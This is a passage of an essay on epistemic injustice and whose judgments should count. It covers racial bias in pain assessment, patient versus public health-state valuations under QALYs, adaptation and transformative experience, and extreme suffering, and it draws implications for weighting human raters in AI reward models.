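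In the same analysis, a worse X-ray grade doubled the rate of surgery, while worse reported pain raised it by only 5%, which could be due to chance. The 5% understates pain's influence because the analysis had already adjusted for the three groups, which depended partly on pain. The records also lacked information about insurance, income and whether patients wanted an operation. They are consistent with surgeons trusting X-rays more than patients' reports, but they don't prove it.

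### Evidence that doctors discount reports of pain

Sickle-cell disease is a harsher example. In this inherited disorder, which in the United States mostly affects Black people, misshapen blood cells block vessels and cause attacks of severe pain. Patients told Medical Xpress (2023) that doctors suspect them of wanting drugs to get high. One described having to "put on an entire show" to convince staff of the need for care.

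*The impact of race and disease on sickle cell patient wait times* (2013) compared waiting times in a national sample of emergency visits from 2003 to 2008. Patients with sickle-cell disease waited 25% longer to see a doctor than patients in general, and race statistically accounted for this difference. They also waited 50% longer than patients with a broken arm or leg, even after adjustment for race and the urgency staff had assigned to the case. Disbelief may be part of the reason, because a fracture shows up on an X-ray, while staff have to take a sickle-cell patient's word for the pain. Hospitals could also have other reasons for seeing fractures quickly.

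That study timed the wait for a doctor, and the wait for pain relief can be longer. The American Society of Hematology's *Individuals with Sickle Cell Disease Face Long Delays to Pain Care* (2025) describes 66 visits by sickle cell patients to one hospital in Baltimore. National guidelines put these patients in the second most urgent of five categories, but staff put 65% of them in the third. The median wait for a first dose was 65 minutes in the correct category and 178 minutes in the less urgent one. Four patients left without any medication. Both groups reported similar levels of pain, typically nine out of ten, so the patients' ratings don't explain why one group waited longer.

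Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, looked for beliefs that might explain such decisions. They gave 222 White medical students and junior doctors two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient. The participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. They then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of which were false (for example, that Black people have thicker skin). About half thought at least one of the false statements was possibly, probably or definitely true.

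Participants with more false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower and recommended less accurate treatment for that patient. Those with fewer false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, but their treatment recommendations showed no bias. Because the two rating biases offset each other, participants as a whole did not rate the Black patient's pain lower.

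These participants were judging the pain of imaginary patients, but Hoffman and colleagues also cite studies of real ones. In one, doctors rated pain lower than the patients themselves did for 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of others. In another, 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients with broken limbs got painkillers, although the two groups reported similar pain. That second gap may since have closed, judging by the title of a study that draws on the records of more than a million emergency patients, *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*.

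People who share a patient's race do not necessarily estimate that patient's pain better. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that both Black and White Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain, and traced the assumption to beliefs about social status. In a follow-up analysis of the 2016 data, Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment*, found that non-White trainees held the false beliefs about as often as White trainees but did not show the same bias in their ratings. The sample included only 111 non-White trainees, so this result is suggestive at best. For a developer, asking Black patients about their own pain is safer than asking Black annotators to estimate other people's.

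### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker called this kind of wrong testimonial injustice. It occurs when a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose true account a White jury won't believe. A doctor who doubts a sickle-cell patient because of a stereotype about drug-seeking also commits testimonial injustice, but one who has a good reason for doubt or makes an honest mistake does not, even if the patient is just as badly off.

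Hermeneutical injustice happens when a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their experience, because people like them have had too little part in forming its shared concepts. It occurs before anyone has the chance to disbelieve the speaker. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at an American university in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her. She had trouble explaining on a benefits form why she had left, because the term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist.

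Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued in 2014 that ill people are especially vulnerable to being unfairly disbelieved and to being misunderstood. Doctors may presume that a sick person is confused or too emotional to be reliable, and many aspects of illness are hard to put into words that others understand. Carel and Kidd also blame health services for favouring ways of giving evidence that suit clinicians better than patients. *Perspectives of Black Patients on Racism Within Emergency Care* reports similar complaints, including from people who felt clinicians had not fully heard them. Several no longer wanted to deal with the health system at all, so an AI developer would have trouble finding them.

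In 2020, Eleanor Byrne warned in her work on chronic fatigue syndrome that efforts to avoid epistemic injustice can obstruct legitimate inquiry into what is wrong with a patient. Her warning seems right about causes. A patient can be the best authority on how exhausted they are and still be mistaken about why, and a doctor who considers an explanation the patient dislikes isn't necessarily discounting what the patient says. The warning is a weaker reason to doubt that the patient is exhausted.

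### Parity or privilege

Justice requires people who wrongly discount what a group says to stop doing so, but it doesn't obviously require them to give that group more credibility than everyone else.

Suppose 50 people who have lived with severe pain and 50 who haven't rate how harmful a chatbot's answer about painkillers is, from 0 to 10. Everyone in the first group says 8 and everyone in the second says 4. If all the ratings count equally, the average is 6. If the developers distrust people in pain and count each of their ratings as half, the average drops to 5.33. If they count those ratings double instead, it rises to 6.67, which is equally far from 6. Anyone who objects to the discount because the two groups are equally reliable has the same reason to object to the double weight.

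Fricker likewise thinks a hearer who suspects prejudice in their own judgment should raise the speaker's credibility only to the level it would have had without the prejudice.

A fair hearer would trust a patient more than a radiologist about how much the patient's knee hurts, because the patient has better evidence. But this extra weight comes from what the patient knows, so a patient whom nobody had ever doubted would deserve just as much of it.

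The correction should also match the discount, but developers may not know how large the discount is or whether there is one. A rule that added half a point to every trainee's estimate of a Black patient's pain would have reduced bias in one half of Hoffman and colleagues' sample and increased it in the other. Language models raise the same difficulty. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) repeated the experiment on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. GPT-4 endorsed 9% of the false beliefs and Gemini Pro 24%, compared with 12% for the human trainees. Neither model rated Black patients' pain lower overall, but as with the trainees, endorsing more false beliefs was associated with lower ratings for Black patients.

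The most recent audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), gave 17 models the same medical cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. It found even less bias than earlier audits, as no difference in pain ratings remained statistically significant after correction. The results for opioids were less certain, because part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Giving extra weight to Black patients' reports in a model that doesn't discount them would create a new bias.

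The main tests, however, left out the patients' own pain ratings, so they show that models treat the same symptoms alike but don't show that models accept patients' reports of pain. Equal treatment also doesn't help when the measure itself is flawed. A radiologist who graded every knee by the same rules, without knowing the patient's race, would still have missed what Pierson's network found.

### Reasons to go beyond equal weight

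One reply is that past exclusion justifies over-correcting for a while. Suppose people with severe pain make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and its developers have 900 ratings, none from this group, and plan to collect 300 more. If they recruit in proportion, they will get 30 ratings from people with severe pain, or 2.5% of the total. To bring the group up to 10% of all 1,200 ratings, they need 120 of the new ratings to come from it. That is 40% of the new ratings, four times the group's share of users. After that, they can go back to recruiting 10%.

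This is a good argument for a temporary preference, because the old ratings still affect the system and the developers can calculate when to stop. It doesn't support a permanent preference, and it applies only while the old data remains in use. If the developers delete that data and start again, proportional recruitment is enough, unless they owe the group something for having ignored it. Even then, that obligation wouldn't be a reason to think the group's judgments are more accurate.

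A different reason for extra effort is that patients may have no accepted way to describe what is happening to them. A developer could then believe their answers completely and still learn very little. Counting their ratings five times would not help if the form had no category for the harm they had in mind. Carel and Kidd suggest helping patients describe their experience with ideas from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the first-person point of view. A developer could similarly seek out people with severe pain, give them more time than other annotators and let them change the questions.

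Pierson's study shows how such a gap can persist. The radiologists' scale had no grade for some of the damage that hurt Black patients, so even careful grading would have missed it. The patients' pain scores allowed the network to find this damage without anyone having to identify it first. But a knee X-ray provides a physical check on what patients report, and most of the harms that annotators judge have no equivalent.

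### Too much credibility

Fricker did not think that giving someone too much credibility was normally a testimonial injustice. She argued that credibility, unlike wealth, has no fixed supply to share out. José Medina disagreed in a 2011 paper, arguing that people judge credibility by comparison, so trusting one speaker too much tends to mean trusting others too little. The jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* doubts Robinson partly because it is too ready to believe his White accusers.

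Fricker may well be right about conversation, since a nurse can believe two patients at once. But Medina's point holds when ratings are averaged. When the developers in the example counted sufferers' ratings double, everyone else's share of the result fell from a half to a third. Those others may include people whose suffering doesn't fit the developers' definition.

Emmalon Davis argued in 2016 that giving someone too much credibility can also wrong them. A teacher who asks the only Black student in a class what Black people think relies on a stereotype, even if a flattering one, and gives the student a job that nobody else has. Something similar could happen to a torture survivor whom a company treats as an authority on suffering in general. The company would be responding to its idea of what survivors are like, and might stop listening if the survivor said something unexpected.

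### Epistemic injustice in AI training

In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) worry that a reward model can learn the majority's preferences and lose everyone else's. They calculate how often a model wrongly predicts each person's judgments, then measure how unequally the errors are distributed, using formulas economists developed for income inequality. If a model is wrong 10% of the time about nine people and 40% of the time about the tenth, its average error is only 13%, even though it is wrong about the tenth person four times as often as about the others.

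They want the model to represent each person's preferences about equally well, even when those preferences differ. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who held that institutions should give priority to the worst-off, and one of their measures uses only the error for the person whose judgments the model predicts worst. That person has not necessarily suffered more than anyone else. Two of their three datasets record preferences about AI-generated images and ratings of jokes, so the person with the highest error may just have unusual taste in images or humour.

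Several of the measures also give a perfect score to a model that is equally bad at predicting everyone, so developers would need to check the overall error too. To calculate any of this, they need to know which ratings came from the same person. Gowaikar and colleagues note that several widely used collections of human feedback, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, don't record this.

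## Illness and disability: whether patients or the public should set the values

Pierson's team could compare patients' reports of knee pain with X-rays, but an X-ray can't show how bad it is to live with a painful knee compared with losing one's sight or dying five years earlier. Health services have to make such comparisons when they decide which treatments to pay for, and many do it by scoring how bad each condition is. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether the scores should come from people who have the condition or from the public.

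### Quality-adjusted life years and the time trade-off

Economists usually measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between. Economists multiply the number of years by their value, so four extra years at 0.75 come to three QALYs. Raising someone's health from 0.7 to 1 for ten years also adds three QALYs.

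The time trade-off is a common way to find the values. An interviewer asks someone to compare living for ten years in a certain state of health and then dying with a shorter life in full health, and changes the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If that length is eight years, the state's value is eight divided by ten, or 0.8, where full health is 1. This assumes that people weigh every year alike. Someone who refuses to give up any time because they want to see a child grow up will give the state a value of 1, however much they dislike it.

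Researchers also use the standard gamble, in which they ask what risk of immediate death a person would accept for a chance of full health. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 20% values the state at 0.8. In a third method, people mark a point on a scale. Some people consider certain states worse than death, and those states get negative values.

Agencies rarely run these exercises for each disease. Patients in a drug trial usually fill in a short questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A table called a value set then converts each combination of answers into a number. The patients describe their health, but whoever supplied the values in the table judged how it compares with full health and death.

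### How patients' ratings differ from other people's

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders imagine such lives as undesirable. Albrecht and Devlieger thought a good life depended on balance between body, mind and spirit, and on good relations with other people. Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, rejected the label "paradox", and there is none if the outsiders are simply wrong. But nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not rate their quality of life as good or excellent, so the study doesn't show that disability makes no difference.

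Some outsiders expect life with a disability to be much worse than patients say it is. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff expected they would rate their own that way if they had the same condition. The disability-rights group Not Dead Yet compiled these figures for a campaign against assisted suicide, so it had reason to pick striking ones. Emergency staff also meet patients in the first hours after an injury and seldom see how they are living years later.

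Across many conditions the average gap is much smaller. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) includes a meta-analysis with Anne Stiggelbout, first published in 2010, that pooled 30 studies comparing patients' values with other people's. Patients' values were higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the values followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would rate a condition as less bad than a randomly chosen outsider would about 56% of the time. On the time trade-off the gap was 0.05, which means patients would give up about six months less out of ten years for full health. An earlier meta-analysis had found no difference, but Peeters and Stiggelbout think it may have counted several results from the same people as if they were independent.

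The gap seems to depend on whose health the patients are valuing. When patients used the time trade-off to value their own health, their answers were 0.24 above other people's, or nearly two and a half years out of ten. When both groups valued a written description of a condition, the difference was 0.02. The larger figure comes from three studies, and Peeters and Stiggelbout say the contrast needs confirming. One explanation is that a description lists symptoms and leaves out the friends, work and hobbies that patients still have. Peeters and Stiggelbout suggest another, that people value what they already have more highly.

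If the contrast holds up, what people are asked may matter as much as who is asked. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates these two choices and notes that the debate has mostly been about whose values to use. An AI developer who recruits disabled annotators to rate scenarios about strangers is asking them to value a description, and may get much the same answers anyone else would give.

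Peeters and Stiggelbout also found that, on rating scales, health professionals and people answering on patients' behalf gave about the same values as patients, while the public gave lower ones. They attributed this to contact with patients. This supports Tilton's view that outsiders can learn, although the emergency staff in Gill's figures evidently hadn't learned.

Some researchers explain the gap without assuming that one side is mistaken. *It must be awful for them* suggests that people are most sensitive to changes close to their own position. A healthy person may see a large difference between perfect health and mild asthma but very little between two severe disabilities, while a severely disabled person may see the reverse. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected instead that most of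 the gap comes from the measuring methods. Peeters and Stiggelbout's results give this some support, since patients and others did not differ on the standard gamble. But most people are so averse to risking death that they rate almost every health state highly on that test, which could hide a real difference.

### People who have recovered

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006) reports a survey of 195 people who had been given one, 100 of whom had since regained normal bowel function through surgery. On the time trade-off, the former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than the current patients did. Inexperience can't explain the difference, because both groups had lived with the condition.

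The former patients may have remembered life with a colostomy as worse than it was. The current patients may have forgotten what life was like before, or come to terms with something they could not change. The two groups may also have had different experiences, since people with a temporary colostomy have less time to get used to it and less reason to try. *Happily Hopeless* (2009), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that patients with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives in the months after surgery, while those who could hope for a reversal did not.

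A rule that favours "people with experience of the condition" does not determine whether to favour current or former patients. Current patients know more about what a colostomy is like now, but former patients have more recent experience of living both with and without one. That experience is relevant because respondents to a time trade-off question must compare the two.

### Where patients may give the lower rating

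Pain seems to reverse the usual pattern. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that patients with pain valued being in pain lower than people without pain did. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that outsiders underestimate conditions that are subjective and have no clear outward sign. Their result concerns how people value a state of pain, not how accurately they remember an acute pain afterwards.

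Mental illness may be another exception, but Peeters and Stiggelbout's meta-analysis left out studies of mental health. The best hint comes from *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013), in which members of the public valued their own current health. Anxiety and depression lowered the values more than any other kind of problem. When members of the British public value imaginary states, pain counts most, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE. The comparison is only suggestive because the countries and methods differ. Depression might also lower people's ratings of everything, which raises the question of their capacity to judge.

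Pain and depression may both be exceptions because they keep drawing the patient's attention. Someone who uses a wheelchair can spend most of the day thinking about other things, which is much harder for someone in constant pain. If so, we can't predict from a condition's severity alone whether patients will rate it better or worse than outsiders do.

### L. A. Paul on transformative experience

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way. Tasting a durian for the first time is a trivial example. Paul calls such an experience transformative if it also changes what the person cares about, and her examples include becoming a parent and gaining a new sense.

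On the standard view of rational choice, people estimate how good each outcome would be for them, multiply by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that people can't value a new way of life from their own point of view unless they know what living it would be like. Nobody can know this about a transformative experience beforehand, so people can't choose in the standard way whether to have one. Even if they could foresee what it would be like, they wouldn't know whether to judge it by their present values or by the ones they would have afterwards.

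The argument weakens the case for using the time trade-off to test the public's knowledge. A healthy person who values paralysis at 0.4 is making the kind of forecast that Paul thinks people can't make. Such forecasts also appear in arguments about AI. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that advanced AI could bring about futures worse than extinction. To show that some lives are worse than death, they cite a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients said that incontinence, relying on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed were each worse than death. They acknowledge that these were predictions, not reports of experience. They add that some people in bad health have chosen euthanasia, which is better evidence, but only about those people.

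The person who has been through the change isn't necessarily the better judge. Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and tell you they love it. They know what it is like, but the bite may also have changed what they want. Likewise, a man who values life with paralysis at 0.8 may have learned, for example, that his friends would stay and that he could still work, in which case his earlier, gloomier forecast was wrong. Or he may have stopped caring about things that used to matter to him, such as climbing mountains. Then his earlier and later selves disagree about what makes a life good, and his experience doesn't show which of them is right.

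Paul's argument also applies to disabled people's forecasts. In a time trade-off, respondents compare their condition with full health, but someone born blind has never experienced sight. If healthy people can't put a value on blindness, it is hard to see how a person born blind could say how many years of life sight would be worth.

### Paul's critics

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2015 that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. For example, friends with similar tastes can tell you whether you would enjoy a durian. Paul thinks that someone who made the biggest choices of their life purely on other people's reports would be giving up their own point of view. That may be a good reply when the choice is whether to have a child, but it has little force for a health service or an AI developer, who aren't choosing a life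 for themselves. They can use the reports as evidence, and reports from people who have had the experience are usually the best available.

Elizabeth Harman's 2009 work on the thought "I'll be glad I did it" points to a limit on that evidence. A teenager who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad to have had it, but it might have been better to wait. People become attached to the life they have, so someone can be sincerely glad of a life that includes a disability even if a different life would have gone better for them.

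In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and combines their values in a weighted average. If a woman valued a condition at 0.4 before she had it and values it at 0.8 now, equal weights would give 0.6. Averaging avoids declaring one self right. But somebody still has to choose the weights, which is the problem health agencies started with.

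### When adaptation makes testimony less reliable

Adaptation is the change in people's feelings and standards as they live with a condition. The economist Amartya Sen has long warned against taking the resulting contentment at face value. In a 2002 article in the *BMJ*, he noted that people in the Indian state of Kerala reported far more illness than people in Bihar, although they lived much longer. Kerala had better schools and more clinics, so its people were more likely to know that a complaint was treatable. A government that relied on self-reports alone would therefore send its doctors to Kerala, even though it was the healthier state.

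The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to expect better. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that shrink to fit bad circumstances. Nussbaum responds with a list of things that everyone should be able to have or do, such as being in good health, whether or not they have learned to live without them.

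Elizabeth Barnes, who defends disabled people's testimony in *The Minority Body* (2016), thinks philosophers have misused the idea that people adapt to bad circumstances. We have independent reasons to think malnutrition is bad, so we can discount the contentment of people who are used to it. But how bad disability is remains in dispute, so someone who dismisses a blind woman's account of her good life because she has "adapted" has assumed the answer. The same reasoning would let anyone dismiss gay people who say they are happy. In Barnes's view, a physical disability doesn't by itself make a person worse off, though it can make particular parts of life harder.

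Barnes's critics object that if this were true, there would be nothing very wrong with causing a disability. She replies that forcing a large change on someone is wrong even if their life afterwards is no worse, partly because the transition is hard. This reply is reasonable for adults but less convincing for babies, who have no established way of life to lose. Her account also covers only physical disability. It gives no reason to think depression is neutral, and people with depression seldom say that it is.

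Barnes seems right that adaptation alone is no reason to disbelieve somebody, but some kinds of adaptation improve a person's judgment of their condition and others may not. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Menzel and colleagues tried to sort them, and *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of arguments on both sides, quotes several of their examples. A chronically ill person may become more skilful at using their remaining abilities, and a paralysed former cyclist may take up exercise in a wheelchair. Healthy people who overlook these possibilities are mistaken about what the condition is like.

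Other people change their goals or come to define health differently, and it is less clear that this makes them better informed. The stoics on Menzel's list learn to want only what they can get, which may be wise but would make almost any condition look mild. Menzel and colleagues also considered people who no longer remember or acknowledge what full health was like, and their comparisons seem unreliable. A value of 0.8 could come from any of these changes, so an agency would have to ask patients why they chose it.

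### Measuring feelings instead of preferences

In a 2008 article, Paul Dolan and Daniel Kahneman criticised both sides of the dispute. The time trade-off measures what people would choose, which they argued is a poor guide to how people feel while living with a condition. The public has to imagine the condition, and patients have to imagine full health. Dolan and Kahneman wanted economists to measure people's experience more directly.

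In a separate paper that year, which Helgesson and colleagues quote, Dolan gave a reason why healthy people's forecasts tend to be too gloomy. They picture the change from one state to another and judge it by its worst and earliest effects, which for many conditions are the same. Someone who imagines going blind thinks of the first weeks, when they would be frightened and unable to cross a road, and forgets the thirty years that follow.

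Measuring feelings would avoid this mistake but worsen Sen's problem, because a person who stays cheerful in terrible conditions would appear to need no help. People also care about more than how they feel from hour to hour. For example, a woman might be in a good mood most days and still be willing to give up several years of life to walk again.

### What Sweden and the United Kingdom chose

Most agencies use the public's values. An influential American panel recommended them in 1996, and so does the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. In favour of patients' values, about 50 of the 82 articles that Helgesson and colleagues reviewed used the argument that patients know better what their condition is like. One argument for the public's values is that taxpayers should decide how to spend their own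 money. In Coyne's terms, this gives taxpayers authority without making their answers more accurate. Another is that patients might exaggerate because they have an interest in the outcome, but when patients have adapted to their condition, their honest answers tend to weaken the case for funding their treatment.

Sweden is the best-known exception. Helgesson and colleagues quote older guidance in which its Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) preferred the judgments of people in a condition to those of members of the public who had the condition described to them. TLV's *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), its guidelines on medicines since 1 October, require quality weights to start from what patients report about their own quality of life. Drug companies can obtain these reports with a time trade-off or a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. If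 they use a questionnaire, they must state which value set they applied.

The paragraph on quality weights no longer ranks one kind of value set above the other, so a company could apparently collect patients' answers and convert them with the public's values. This may change little in practice, because TLV's consultation on the draft, *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025), described the criteria for assessing a medicine's cost as ones the agency already used.

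The choice of value set greatly changes the scores of the worst health states. *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*, a study of Swedish hip-replacement patients, reports that the worst state on the questionnaire scores 0.34 in Burström and colleagues' time trade-off values, which came from a survey of more than 45,000 people. In the British public's values it scores about −0.6, so a year in that state cancels out more than half a year of full health. National differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, interviewed 785 members of the Swedish public about imaginary states and arrived at −0.31 for the worst one.

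Neither Swedish figure is obviously right. They come from different versions of the questionnaire, and the simple form of the time trade-off can't produce a negative value, because nobody can give up more than ten years out of ten. Very ill people are also the least likely to answer a survey. Peeters and Stiggelbout mention a study of states worse than death in which most patients could not complete or understand the task.

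The United Kingdom reconsidered its value set in 2026. The old set used data from the early 1990s, and NICE argued that it no longer reflected what the public cared about. Patients helped to shape the new study, but the values again came from the general population. NICE confirmed on 27 August that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the drug companies' trade association.

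### How a milder rating can lower a condition's priority

Suppose the public values a condition at 0.6, patients value it at 0.8, and a £90,000 treatment would restore patients to full health for ten years. The treatment gains four QALYs at £22,500 each by the public's values, but only two at £45,000 each by the patients' values. In April, NICE (2026) raised the range of costs it normally accepts to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. The treatment would therefore look like good value if NICE used the public's values, but too expensive if it used the patients'.

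The effect is the opposite for treatments that keep people alive. If a different drug costs £240,000 and gives someone with the same condition ten more years, it gains six QALYs by the public's values, at £40,000 each, or eight by the patients' values, at £30,000 each. Patients' testimony that their lives are good therefore strengthens the case for saving those lives and weakens the case for curing the condition.

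A change in the British public's values had a similar effect. NICE had researchers recalculate 39 past decisions with the new value set. Patients' total QALYs rose in all the appraisals reviewed, both with and without the new treatment. The cost per QALY of cancer drugs fell by a median of 12%. For drugs that improved life without extending it, in conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, the median QALY gain shrank by 37% and the cost per QALY rose by 59%.

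Those last figures come from only ten appraisals, and NICE does not expect patients to lose much access, partly because small price cuts could make up the difference. Lamb says that patients could lose access to some medicines, though his association represents the companies that would have to cut their prices. The comparison shows how judging an illness to be milder can make its treatment look like worse value, but it didn't test patients' testimony, because both sets of values came from the public.

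In Sweden, patients who rate their condition as milder can weaken the case for funding their treatment in two ways. The treatment appears to gain them fewer QALYs, and TLV, the agency that decides which medicines to subsidise, may also be willing to pay less for each QALY. This is because TLV accepts a higher cost per QALY for more severe conditions, and it may consider how many QALYs patients lose when it judges severity.

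NICE has a severity rule too, which multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 for conditions in which patients lose the most health. Such a rule lets an agency favour the worst-off openly, without using an inflated estimate of how bad their lives are. It also separates trusting what people say about their condition from giving priority to helping them, which "special weight for sufferers" can conflate.

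Using patients' values doesn't always make a treatment look less beneficial, because the benefit is the difference in value between two states. Helgesson and colleagues quote the argument that the public may undervalue improvements from one severe state to another. Healthy people might rate being unable to leave bed at 0.05 and being able to sit in a wheelchair at 0.10, while patients might rate them at 0.45 and 0.60. The patients rate both states higher, but they also value the improvement three times as much, at 0.15 rather than 0.05.

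Giving extra weight to experience could also lower a harm's score in a reward model. Suppose ten wheelchair users and ten other people rate, from 0 to 10, how bad it would be if a chatbot's advice led to a spinal injury. The wheelchair users all say 5 and the others all say 9. Equal weight gives an average of 7, and counting the wheelchair users double gives 6.33. Training a chatbot on the second figure would make it slightly less likely to avoid causing paralysis, which is probably the opposite of what the developer wanted. It might also make the chatbot less likely to tell a newly paralysed person that their life is ruined, which would be an improvement. The developer could get this improvement without weakening the chatbot's avoidance of causing paralysis by asking separately how bad it is to become paralysed and how bad it is to live with paralysis, since wheelchair users injured as adults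 know about both.

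## Extreme pain: judgments made during it, after it and without it

People who have a long-term condition rate it as milder than outsiders do for most conditions, but Damschroder and colleagues found that people in pain rate pain as worse than outsiders do. Some writers on ethics think outsiders most badly misjudge the most extreme suffering, such as torture or being burned alive. Hardly anyone has felt anything like it, so most people treat it as one bad thing among many. If these writers are right, an AI system that learns from ordinary people's judgments will give this suffering too little weight.

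### The argument from experience

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, made this argument in a debate about AI. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which a powerful AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In his essay *CEV*, published on the forum LessWrong in January 2013, Tomasik objected that the result would depend on arbitrary choices about whose minds to include and how to extrapolate from them. He also did not want some people's values included at all, such as the wish to spread life through the universe however much that life suffers. In the discussion below the essay, he added that people don't take severe suffering seriously enough, and that many may never have experienced anything that bad.

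Another commenter replied that CEV already deals with this, because it is based on what people would want if they understood the scale of the suffering involved. That reply works only if learning facts is enough. Someone can know that a disease leaves a million people in agony and still not know what the agony is like. To convey that, the extrapolation would have to give people something close to a memory of being tortured, and presumably also memories of falling in love, finishing a life's work and whatever else they might weigh against torture. Tomasik later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV as a compromise between people with different values, though he still worried about what results it might produce.

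Brian Tomasik argues partly from his own experience in *How Important Is Experiencing Suffering for Caring about Suffering?*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. At 15 he developed an inflamed oesophagus. For two or three hours after a meal the pain was so bad that he paced around his room, and for two or three months he ate almost nothing. He thinks this is probably one reason preventing suffering seems so urgent to him. He has been free of the pain since about 2008, and he can see how someone who had known only a life like his present one might decide that suffering isn't very significant.

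Tomasik also gives counterexamples. Many of the activists he knows in Switzerland and Berlin came to the cause through theory and have not suffered much. He believes people who have suffered a lot are more likely to join, but he has no figures, and the people he meets are a skewed sample. Someone who went through something terrible and concluded that love or knowledge matters more would have little reason to join a movement against suffering.

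One critic told Tomasik that his illness had biased him, like a man who keeps a year's supply of food because he went hungry as a child. Tomasik answered, in another essay on the website Reducing Suffering, "My moral biases are what make me me." That may be a good enough reason for him to keep his values, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt them. A developer who consults sufferers for evidence, in Coyne's sense, needs the stronger claim that suffering taught them something true about how bad suffering is.

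Other writers do make the stronger claim. In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argued that the badness of suffering grows faster than its intensity. If so, people who imagine torture by scaling up a toothache will underestimate it more the worse the torture is. Vinding adds in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that even thinking about extreme suffering is unpleasant, so people avoid doing so and easily believe that things can't be that bad.

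*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) applies a similar worry to AI policy. It covers people who misuse AI and AI that escapes control with the wrong goals, but it especially emphasizes uncontrolled AI that has successfully learned society's values when those values are flawed. Better alignment techniques would only make such an AI copy the flaws more faithfully. It might expand factory farming or create artificial minds that suffer, because the people it learned from did not object strongly enough.

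Leighton and Veldran want developers and policymakers to prioritize preventing suffering and to assess how AI systems affect it. Their main recommendations do not include giving extra weight to sufferers' judgments. Giving that extra weight would not directly help factory-farmed animals, which can't give testimony.

### Judging torture with an arm in ice water

The argument from experience assumes that people who aren't in pain underestimate it. The psychologist George Loewenstein calls such mistakes empathy gaps. He told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Crossing the Line*, that people in one emotional or physical state "cannot appreciate or predict another one".

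Loewenstein, Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell tested the idea in 2011, after American officials had insisted that methods such as waterboarding and stress positions were not torture. In the four experiments in *What Constitutes Torture?*, some participants felt a mild version of the pain that an interrogation method causes and others did not. Some were left out of a computer ball game by other players just before they judged solitary confinement, and some kept an arm in ice water while they judged exposure to cold. The participants in pain were more likely than the others to call the methods torture or to think them unethical.

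This difference doesn't show which group was mistaken, because pain might make people exaggerate. The researchers designed the fourth experiment to settle that, and concluded that people who were not in pain had underestimated it. But they could test this only with pain mild enough to cause in a laboratory. People probably underestimate torture too, perhaps by more, but nobody can test that experimentally.

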